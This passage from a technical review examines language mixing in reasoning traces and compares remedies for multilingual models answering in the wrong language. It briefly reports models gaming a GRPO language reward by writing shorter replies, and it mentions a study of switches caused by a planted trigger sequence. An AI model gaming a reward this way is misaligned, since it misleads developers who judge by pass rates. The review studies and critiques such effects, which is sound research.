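### Forcing the reasoning into one script

To test whether the language of the reasoning affects accuracy, Wang and colleagues blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while the model wrote its trace, then lifted the restriction for the answer. They tested three distilled models on the puzzles.

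For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts, accuracy was lowest when the model had to reason in the prompt's own script, and much higher when it had to use Latin letters or Chinese characters. Reasoning in Latin letters improved accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. For English, French and Chinese prompts, the native script worked about as well as no restriction, and switching to the other script reduced accuracy.

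These results show that the choice of script matters, but allowing both Latin letters and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them, so they don't show that mixing helps. A simpler explanation is that the models reason best in the languages they have practiced most. If so, spontaneous switches from Hindi to English may help because the model then reasons in English, and switching earlier might help more. The method can't test this for French, because French and English share a script.

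### Does the trace follow the latent language?

Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to models solving the puzzles, recording the script of the most probable token at each layer. For Hindi prompts, Latin letters dominated the 70B model's layers, and Devanagari appeared only in the last ones. As the puzzles got harder, Latin letters became more common both in the layers and in the written traces. For Arabic and Hindi prompts in three models, the correlation between Latin letters' share in the layers and their share in the traces across difficulty levels was between 0.72 and 0.996.

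They conclude that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. The correlations are high, but they rest on at most seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate. Some of the agreement is guaranteed, because the lens gives the model's actual output at the last layer. Latin letters in the middle layers aren't necessarily English, since Saji and colleagues found romanized Hindi there in other models.

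A latent preference for English also can't explain when a model switches languages, because models such as Llama-2 have this preference even when they answer correctly in Chinese. Explaining a particular switch would require finding what changed just before it.

### Short English phrases in Chinese reasoning

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied individual switches between Chinese and English, using the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500 in both languages. QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental 2024 model from Alibaba, mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts but in only 0.6% of its responses to English ones.

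The 77.4% makes the mixing sound more extensive than it was. Only 4.28% of the tokens in responses to Chinese prompts were in English, even though these responses averaged 7.22 switches. Most switches were to short phrases such as "undefined", which is one token in English and two in Chinese. Others were to technical terms or stock phrases such as "wait a minute". The count excludes formulas but includes the English heading "Final Answer", so an otherwise Chinese response with this heading would count as mixed.

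The model sometimes switched entirely to English after running into difficulty. Li and colleagues suggest that it may be looking for a new approach, but it often failed to solve the problem afterward. The difficulty could cause both the switch and the wrong answer.

### Which training stage produces the switches?

Li and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. These are results for the Chinese MATH500 prompts:

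| Model | Latest kind of training | Responses with a switch | Switches per response | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
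| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards triggers the mixing. The results for the Qwen models support this, but R1-Zero switched languages in only slightly more responses than DeepSeek-V3, and in fewer than R1, even though R1's training rewarded language consistency. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding may explain the conflict with DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero also wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language than R1 did, so which of the two mixes more depends on the measure.

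Better evidence comes from versions of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model saved during reinforcement learning. The share of responses to English prompts that mixed languages rose from 25% before this training to 86% after 1,200 steps and 100% after 1,800. These percentages are consistent with samples of 64 responses per version, so individual values are imprecise, but the increase is large.

The training method, which DeepSeek also used, can reinforce mixing without rewarding it directly. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. With $r_i$ for the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

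$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose two mixed responses are both correct, but one of two Chinese-only responses is wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and the incorrect one has −1.73. On average, training makes the mixed responses more likely and the Chinese-only ones less likely, even if mixing languages did not help the model reach the right answer. In the small model, mixed responses scored higher than monolingual ones up to step 800, but not at step 1,200.

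*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a related effect, in which reasoning traces drift towards the language that dominated pretraining as reasoning performance improves. The drift was stronger on difficult tasks and with more random sampling. Li and colleagues call their claim about the training stage preliminary because the models they compared differ in more than one stage.

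### Helpful and harmful switches

Li and colleagues tested whether switching helps by blocking English words while QwQ-32B-Preview responded to Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems, a drop unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0017$). But on 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. They attribute the gain to the model being better at such questions in Chinese.

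Blocking English lowered this model's accuracy on MATH500, but part of the drop may come from the method of blocking. Each block forces the model to use a word to which it assigned a lower probability, and this can happen many times in one response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could reduce accuracy by itself. Blocking equally likely Chinese words equally often would be a useful control.

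They then tested switches one at a time, preventing natural ones and forcing others where both languages were likely. A switch counted as helpful if the model got the problem right only with it, and harmful if the model got the problem right only without it. In the held-out MATH500 data, 79% of 2,144 switches made no difference, 241 were helpful and 204 were harmful. On the exam questions, 382 were helpful and 268 were harmful, although blocking English altogether had improved accuracy on those questions.

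Some of these labels are probably accidental, because changing almost any word can change how a long argument proceeds. Replacing Chinese words with other Chinese words would show how often this happens.

Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, or probe, on these labels, using the model's internal states and three other features, such as the direction of the switch. When they used the probe to choose which switches to prevent or force, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the exam questions, averaged over five random splits. Each test set held about a fifth of the problems, so the gains equal one or two problems out of about 100 on MATH500 and less than one question out of about 24 on the exam. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the largest gain was one problem. These gains are promising but too small to establish that the probe can recognize helpful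 switches.

### What language consistency costs

If switches help, making a model stick to one language should reduce its accuracy. To limit mixing, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in its trace that were in the target language,

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}},$$

and added this to its other rewards. In a test on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, consistency declined during training without this reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

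Wang et al. and Li et al. both cite this drop in performance as a sign that mixing languages may help. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single small model and the drop appears only in coding. The reward may also penalize English programming terms in a Chinese trace, which would make coding harder even if switching languages elsewhere didn't help.

In other training experiments, the accuracy lost by keeping a model in the prompt's language varied. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a language-consistency reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when training rewarded only accuracy. Adding a language reward restored consistency without lowering accuracy. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a single model trained on English reasoning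 and ten other languages together kept 95% to 100% of its reasoning in the prompt's language for those ten. A merged model, made by averaging separately trained models, reasoned in English much more often, and the two models' accuracies were within a few points of each other.

How much reasoning in a language other than English hurts performance probably depends on how well the model already knows that language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, rewarded Qwen-3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. A version first trained further on Japanese text switched to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps. Its Japanese reasoning remained competitive with English reasoning on most English tests but did worse on several Japanese ones. Jinnai suggests this may be because the training problems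 were mostly in English, so the gap may not be due to reasoning in Japanese itself.

The strongest case for treating switches as a failure of control comes from models that ignore an explicit request. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena* reports these results for a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of R1, for the easiest problems and the next level up:

| Language | Accuracy | Traces in the requested language | Answers in the requested language |
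|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% → 50.9% | 97.9% → 1.6% | 98.1% → 0.5% |
| Swahili | 4.5% → 35.7% | 89.9% → 1.9% | 85.3% → 1.6% |

Accuracy rose on harder problems as the model switched from the requested language to its dominant one, probably because it reasons much better in that language. But the answers changed language too, which makes them of little use to someone who reads only Swahili.

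### Which kinds of mixing go with correct answers

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined which kinds of language mixing accompany correct answers. Their main analysis covers 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. It adjusts for differences such as question difficulty.

The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when English dominated the trace as when the prompt's language did. Among mixed traces, correct answers were more common when the model used words with the right meaning and balanced the languages more evenly, but less common when it switched very often. Frequent switching had no significant effect in an earlier set of about 7,000 traces. *x1* (2026) also links more mixing to slightly better results, but the difference on one mathematics test was only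 0.26% against 0.21%.

Lin and Jurgens then tried to change how models mix languages. Training on examples of mixed-language reasoning had almost no effect. Training on ordinary sentence translation, with no reasoning, made the mixing more accurate and less frequent. It also raised accuracy in the four languages with the least training data by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1).

They estimate that the changes in language mixing account for part of the gain in accuracy, assuming that nothing else affected both. But translation training could also help a model understand a Yoruba question, which would improve both mixing and accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that translation training helps, but not that better switching is the reason.

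Randomly assigning the language of the trace would give clearer evidence. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes such a study. It would compare results by assigned language, whether or not the model used that language, so that noncompliance wouldn't bias the comparison. This would measure the effect of requesting a language, which could differ from the effect of an unprompted switch.

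### Locating the switches by layer

No published study appears to have identified the layers where spontaneous language switches in reasoning traces arise. Wang and colleagues averaged their lens readings over many puzzles and didn't compare the states just before a switch with those elsewhere in the same trace. Li and colleagues' probe reads layers 0, 15, 31, 47 and 63 of QwQ-32B-Preview but combines them, so its results don't show which layer matters.

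Jinnai applied the logit lens to the first token of the trace. On English science questions, the model trained to reason in Japanese and the model it was trained from had similar readings until the last few layers. There, the readings turned to non-English tokens in the Japanese-trained model and to English tokens in the original. The difference may begin in earlier layers than those where it becomes visible. Jinnai calls the readings suggestive and notes that they can't distinguish Japanese from Chinese. They also cover only the start of a trace, and the model may settle the starting language differently from a switch halfway through.

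*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* did use patching, but to study a switch from English to French caused by a planted trigger sequence. For natural switches, researchers could adapt the patching experiment proposed for confused replies. They would take states from a run told to reason only in Chinese and patch them into a Chinese trace just before an English phrase.

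To find out whether the switch had helped, researchers would have to let the model finish the trace many times with and without the patch and compare the answers. They would also need control patches that disturb the state equally but leave the language unchanged. It would make sense to test short technical terms separately from complete switches to English, since the causes may differ. A term such as "undefined" may appear because the Chinese word is harder to produce, whereas a complete switch after a failed attempt may begin with a change in the reasoning.

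## Correcting the output language, and what a successful correction proves

A developer can correct the language of a model's replies without knowing why it was wrong. They can switch off neurons, retrain a few layers, steer the residual stream, change the token probabilities or train the model to avoid the wrong token. These methods differ in the resources they require and in how they affect names, technical terms and the quality of the answer. Researchers have also used successful corrections as evidence of where the error begins, but a higher pass rate on language checks isn't enough to establish this.

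### Switching off 100 neurons

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze scored how much each feed-forward neuron of Llama3-8B raises the probability of the wrong token. They then set the activations of 100 neurons, about 0.02% of the total, to zero while the model wrote its replies. They compared three ways of choosing the neurons:

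- by frequency, taking the neurons that most often rank among the 300 most important for a confused reply;
- by summed importance, taking those with the highest total score over all confused replies;
- by comparison, taking those whose score drops most between the original model and its multilingual-tuned version on the same input.

The table shows line accuracy in percent for some of the languages.

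| Language | No change | Frequency | Summed importance | Comparison | Multilingual-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74.3 | 75.1 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Italian | 39.8 | 39.5 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Russian | 28.2 | 27.7 | 50.3 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| German | 23.0 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 80.8 | 100.0 |
| Vietnamese | 14.8 | 13.6 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 97.9 |
| Turkish | 37.6 | 36.5 | 67.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
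| Japanese | 17.4 | 19.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 23.1 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Average of 14 | 35.7 | 35.8 | 67.1 | 77.8 | 97.9 |

Choosing by comparison worked best on average, although summed importance did better in Turkish, Japanese, Italian and Vietnamese. Only Portuguese, Chinese and Italian came within 5 points of the model with multilingual tuning, though Nie and colleagues describe the result as on par with that tuning for most languages. The average is not far above the 71% that they reached in the same 14 languages by replacing a single token in each failed reply.

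Switching off 100 neurons chosen by frequency had no effect, so switching off that many neurons isn't enough by itself to correct the output language. This is a useful accidental control, but it doesn't replace a test with random neurons from the same layers, which Nie and colleagues don't report.

The edit slightly lowered average accuracy, from 46.4% to 44.9%, on XNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some languages changed more. Accuracy fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, which is below the one in three expected from guessing. In Turkish, it rose from 46% to 52%. Accuracy at telling positive from negative product reviews barely changed. Both tests only require choosing among a few labels, so they don't measure the quality of the model's longer replies.

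Nie and colleagues also report that the edited replies were more fluent, because perplexity, measured with a small multilingual model, fell from 25.8 to 21.8. However, most of the original replies were in English and most of the edited ones were in the target language. Perplexity varies between languages, so the drop may have little to do with fluency.

The correction also works on prompts that weren't used to choose the neurons. When Nie and colleagues chose neurons on one set of prompts and tested them on another, line accuracy rose from 39.9% to 74.3%. This test can cover at most six of the 15 languages, because the benchmark's prompts for each of the others come from a single source.

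The best version of the method requires a multilingual-tuned copy of the model, and anyone who has one could use that copy instead. Nie and colleagues reply that the tuned model sometimes adds stray HTML tags, apparently learned from its training data, while the edited model doesn't. They show this in examples but don't count how often it happens. They also give no results for English prompts after the edit. If some of the 100 neurons help the model write English, a chat system would have to turn the edit off for English prompts.

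### Retraining the last layers

Tamo and colleagues used lens readings to place the shift to the target language late in the network, and they retrained only the last layers. They trained on 2,000 business questions from MMLU in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with instructions in English and a worked solution in the language of each question. They then tested the models on other MMLU subjects and two other benchmarks.

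These are the results for Qwen-3-32B. Each cell gives language consistency, then task performance, in percent.

| Test | Before | All layers trained | Last layers trained | Random layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English instructions | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.9 / 78.8 | 99.6 / 74.4 | 98.3 / 1.7 |
| MGSM, monolingual | 65.6 / 66.6 | 99.5 / 90.5 | 99.2 / 86.8 | 65.9 / 0.1 |
| MGSM, English instructions | 6.8 / 57.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 | 53.8 / 0.0 |
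| XQuAD, monolingual | 81.1 / 55.5 | 100 / 57.6 | 99.8 / 55.9 | 47.4 / 0.4 |
| XQuAD, English instructions | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 53.5 | 97.9 / 1.1 |
| XQuAD, English distractor | 42.0 / 15.8 | 76.0 / 17.8 | 97.6 / 18.1 | 37.8 / 0.0 |

The English instructions for MMLU tell the model to reason and answer in the language of the question. The 8.4% is therefore a failure to follow an instruction, which weakens the earlier objection that English was a reasonable choice for these prompts.

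Training only the last layers worked nearly as well as training the whole model, and it changed 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters. The paper's main text gives the best setting as the last two layers, but its appendix gives it as the last three. The parameter count matches three layers, since 32 billion parameters spread over 64 layers is about half a billion per layer.

Task performance fell in some languages. Qwen's F1 on Hindi XQuAD fell from 29.5 to 17.1 with Hindi prompts and from 46.2 to 30.9 with English instructions. Training all layers lowered both scores to about 18, so the training examples are a more likely cause than the choice of layers. When Tamo and colleagues trained only the last layer of BLOOM-7.1B, consistency on MMLU rose from 29.5% to 98.7%, but accuracy on Japanese questions fell from 28.9% to 18.3%.

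Tamo and colleagues also checked whether the training had disturbed the frozen layers, and found that a prompt and its translation produced states as similar there as before. They present this as evidence that the model's reasoning remained intact. But each layer receives input only from the layers below it, so the layers below the trained ones must produce the same states as before for the same prompt. The check would have given the same result even if the training had ruined the model.

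### Random layers can pass the language test

The random-layer results show how misleading language consistency can be. On MMLU, training random layers gave 98.3% consistency, almost the same as training the last layers. But accuracy was only 1.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had mostly stopped producing usable answers. A reply that only repeats the question would count as consistent, and LangDetect assigns a language even to nonsense. Consistency also varied by language. On MGSM, 98.4% of replies to French prompts counted as French, but only 1.2% of replies to English prompts counted as English.

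Tamo and colleagues take the collapse in accuracy as support for training the last layers, but their search for good settings suggests another explanation. The table shows Qwen's consistency and accuracy on MMLU, in percent, after different numbers of passes through the training data (epochs).

| Layers trained | 3 epochs | 4 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 99.5 / 67.6 | 99.8 / 69.1 | 99.4 / 76.8 |
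| Last 3 | 99.8 / 68.4 | 99.7 / 70.2 | 87.3 / 40.7 |
| Last 4 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 4.8 | 45.4 / 2.1 |
| Last 5 | 99.5 / 67.5 | 100 / 73.9 | 83.3 / 58.5 |

After four epochs, training the last four layers nearly destroyed the model's accuracy, while training the last three or five worked well. The location of the layers can't explain this difference, because the last four include the last three. The training was probably unstable, and training the random layers may have failed for the same reason. The paper doesn't specify which layers the random selection contained or whether Tamo and colleagues drew more than one set.

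A fairer control would train blocks of two neighboring layers at several depths, repeat each run and adjust the learning rate for each block. If training blocks in the middle of the network led to equally consistent and accurate replies, the success of training the last layers would not be evidence of where the model settles its language.

### Steering while the model writes

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but it can make the answers worse. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* compares its method, ReCoVeR, with an earlier one, LSI. LSI reduced language confusion in all the models tested, but accuracy on MultiQ, a multilingual question-answering test, fell by 4 points in Gemma and almost 12 in Llama. ReCoVeR reduced confusion about as much or more, beating LSI by 8 points for Gemma on the Language Confusion Benchmark. It also raised question-answering accuracy for Qwen and Gemma. A version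 that learns its steering from 4,400 examples raised accuracy further, by 5 points for Qwen and 9 for Gemma, though some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than better language control.

*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also changes the model's states during generation, and reports that this can switch the output to a requested language and reduce language confusion. Its switching tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with 200 question-and-answer sentences in nine languages. Larger models may respond differently.

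Steering seems to work best alongside an instruction. In *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models* (2026), Zwirner, Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage and a question in English and tried to get an answer in another language. For each target language, they found sparse autoencoder features that are more active in that language than in five others, and added the direction of one feature to the residual stream. The table gives the share of answers in the target language and, in parentheses, the share that were also correct.

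| Answer language | Instruction only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% (27%) | 38% (27%) | 84% (60%) |
| Spanish | 29% (18%) | 80% (44%) | 95% (64%) |
| Chinese | 20% (13%) | 82% (46%) | 96% (55%) |

The instruction did poorly partly because this base model was not trained to follow instructions. The results also come from only 100 questions per language, and Zwirner and colleagues report the best of three features for each. Even so, in German, where neither the instruction nor steering did well alone, combining them worked much better. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that steering strengthens the effect of the instruction instead of starting the switch by itself.

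On a translation task, steering alone produced worse translations than a prompt that named the language. With steering, 97% to 99% of the German, Spanish and French translations were in the right language. But BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 44.0 with the prompt to 22.6 with steering for French, and from 24.1 to 8.2 for Japanese.

### Raising the scores of target-language tokens

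The simplest remedy changes nothing inside the network. Language-Aware Token Boosting, the method of Ukarapol and colleagues, adds a constant $\alpha$ to the score of every token written in the target language's characters, and also to numbers, punctuation and the token that ends the reply. If these tokens have a combined probability $P$, the boost changes it to

$$P' = \frac{e^{\alpha}P}{e^{\alpha}P + 1 - P}.$$

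Ukarapol and colleagues use $\alpha = 5$, which multiplies the odds of a Korean token by $e^5 \approx 148$. If Korean tokens have a combined probability of 10% and an English token has 90%, the boost raises the Korean share to 94%. This helps if the English word was a mistake, but if it was an organization's abbreviation that Koreans write in Latin letters, the boost has probably removed a correct word.

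An adaptive version is meant to avoid this by comparing the most probable token in the target language with the most probable one outside it. Only if their probabilities differ by less than 0.8 does it add 1,000 to the scores of target-language tokens, which in effect bans all others. An abbreviation with a probability of 95% is therefore still allowed, but so is a wrong English word with the same probability.

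Ukarapol and colleagues show the difference in a Thai summary of an article about the United Nations drugs agency. When the boost was too large, the model spelled English terms in Thai letters. The adaptive version kept the abbreviation UNODC in Latin letters, which reads more naturally.

In their tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the boost reduced the share of Korean summaries in the wrong language to 10.4%, and the share of Chinese and Arabic ones to zero. The paper doesn't specify whether the boosted prompts also named the target language, but the French results suggest that they did. French and English use the same letters, so the boost should help both about equally. Yet only 0.2% of the French summaries produced with the boost were in the wrong language, compared with 40.6% for the ordinary prompt and 0.2% for a prompt that named French.

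If so, the fair comparison is with the prompt that named the language, which had already corrected most of the errors. The boost still improved on that prompt, most in Korean, where the share had been 27.3%.

The boost doesn't change how probable target-language tokens are relative to each other. Ukarapol and colleagues conclude from this that it preserves quality, and they report no loss on Qwen3-4B, which made no language errors on these summaries even without the boost. But in their table, Hindi ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, fell from 21.8 to 16.6 with the ordinary boost and to 18.4 with the adaptive version. Part of the loss could come from legitimate foreign words, which the boost makes less likely. Another possible cause is that some tokens are only fragments of a Devanagari character, and a filter that checks whole characters may not recognize them as Hindi.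 The ordinary boost had no measurable effect on speed, while the adaptive version made generation about 27% slower.

*Language Confusion Gate* uses a small additional network to decide when to block tokens. It intervenes rarely and leaves the main model unchanged. Blocking is reasonable for a model such as Qwen3-8B because, even at a confusion point, its top three candidates nearly always include a token in the right language. But the gate sorts tokens into broad groups, such as Latin script, so it can't stop a Spanish reply from switching to English. It also puts languages with little training data in one group and can't distinguish between them.

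### Training against the wrong token

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on good replies without penalizing bad ones. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), mixed-language replies became more probable during such training, even though they weren't its target. Three further epochs with ORPO, a method that also penalizes a rejected reply, effectively restricted the mixing.

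A penalty on the whole reply also falls on the correct words around the error. Choo and colleagues therefore train only at the confusion point. Their method, Token-Level Policy Optimization (TLPO), takes the 16 most probable tokens there and gives each a reward $R_i$ that depends on whether it leads to text in a wrong language. With $\pi_i$ for the token's probability and $\mu$ for the average reward weighted by probability, each token gets a training signal of

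$$A_i = \frac{\pi_i (R_i - \mu)}{\sum_j \left|\pi_j (R_j - \mu)\right|}.$$

Suppose the only three candidates are two Korean words with probabilities of 50% and 20%, each with a reward of 1, and a Ukrainian word with a probability of 30% and a reward of 0. Then $\mu$ is 0.7, and the signals are about 0.36, 0.14 and −0.5. The Korean words gain in proportion to their original probabilities, so the training mostly preserves the model's preference between them.

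Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with supervised fine-tuning and with ORPO and DPO, which both learn from pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows percentages averaged over four models and four languages.

| Method | Pass rate, English words ignored | Accuracy | Pass rate, English words as errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
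| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

Supervised tuning has identical accuracy in both halves of the table, so both halves probably show the same models, and nothing in their training discouraged English words. The 47.2% for supervised tuning is therefore not a fair result for the stricter setting.

TLPO has the best averages, but its advantage varies between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy with English ignored was 55.95%, the same as DPO's. In the Arabic version of that model, accuracy on mathematics problems with instructions in Arabic fell from 74.9% to 65.2%, and instruction-following in Arabic from 46.0% to 38.1%. Training takes about 6 to 10 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and Choo and colleagues repeated it for every combination of model and language.

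Treating English words as errors lowered TLPO's accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 0.3 points when the training ignored them. Choo and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the loss of English terms that carry precise meanings. Their detector exempts names and code in both settings, so the training doesn't push the model to translate them, but the stricter setting treats lowercase English technical terms as errors.

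They also tried GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used, with a reward of 1 for replies without language confusion and −1 for all others. Three of the four models began to write shorter replies, which give fewer chances for an error. A developer who looked only at the pass rate might have mistaken this for better language control.

### A repair can work downstream of the fault

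Boosting reduces language confusion by changing token scores after the last layer. Its success doesn't show that the confusion begins there, because raising the scores of Korean tokens helps no matter why they were too low. For the same reason, a successful repair in the last layers doesn't show that the confusion begins in those layers, although this is less obvious.

The invented ten-layer model has two faulty versions. In one, a neuron in layer 5 lowers the language mark for Turkish prompts to −0.3, so layer 8 doesn't respond. In the other, the mark is the correct 2.2, but layer 8 is broken. A developer retrains layer 9 in both versions so that it adds 3 to the word form whenever the mark is above −1. Both versions then answer the Turkish question with *su*, by 4 to 0. They still answer English prompts with *water*, because the mark for those prompts is below −1, at −4.7 in one version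 and −2.2 in the other. Retraining layer 9 therefore corrects the output of both versions, although the faults are in layers 5 and 8.

The success of retraining Qwen's last layers is equally ambiguous. It shows that these layers can learn to produce the right language from the states they receive and from what their attention heads can read in the prompt. The retrained layers might be performing their original function better, or they might have learned to make up for a weak signal from earlier layers.

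Some additional tests would make a repair better evidence of location:

- Apply a change of the same size elsewhere. For neurons, this means switching off random neurons with similar activations in the same layers. For fine-tuning, it means training equally large blocks at other depths.
- Check the content of the replies as well as their language, and read some of them.
- Include English prompts and prompts that the model already answered in the right language. If the edited model can no longer answer in English, the edit has suppressed English instead of correcting the choice.
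- Introduce the supposed fault into a model that works. If the 100 neurons cause confusion, giving them their activations from the original model should make the multilingual-tuned model answer in the wrong language.

Even the last test would show only that the neurons' activity is enough to cause the error, not why they were so active. To find out whether tuning changed a neuron's input weights or the state that reaches it, one could calculate its activation for all four combinations of the weights and states from before and after tuning.

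| | State from the original model | State from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the original model | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Weights from the tuned model | 3.8 | 0.4 |

With these invented values, the activation depends almost entirely on the state, so the error would have begun before this neuron. If the rows differed instead of the columns, that would mean tuning had changed the neuron itself, which would support the late-layer explanation. The calculation needs no further training, and Nie and colleagues already had both models.

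### Choosing a remedy

A developer who only needs replies in the right language doesn't have to locate the fault exactly, but a rough diagnosis helps in choosing a fix.

| Likely cause | Remedy to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws of stray words | A lower temperature, or a gate that blocks other scripts | A lower temperature doesn't help if the wrong word is the most probable one |
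| Competing languages in the prompt | Name the target language in a separate instruction, and translate the instructions and examples | The model may ignore the instruction |
| An instruction that the model ignores | Steering together with the instruction | Too strong a push lowers quality |
| Training that favors English | Multilingual tuning, possibly of the last layers only | Accuracy may fall in some languages |
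| Missing words in the target language | More training on text in that language | Needs suitable text, and takes the most time |

Naming the language takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to try it first. Worked examples also take little effort, but Marchisio and colleagues found that they helped a base model and made its tuned version much worse, so they need testing before use.

Methods that work by script can't correct errors between languages that share one, such as a mix-up of Swedish and Norwegian or a French reply that switches to English. Steering and training don't have this limitation, provided the language-identification tool can tell the two languages apart.

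Blocking foreign words is riskiest when the model lacks a good word in the target language. The model then has to use a less suitable word or, as in the Thai summary, spell the English word in Thai letters. The reply passes a test that checks only the script, even though a reader might have preferred the English term.
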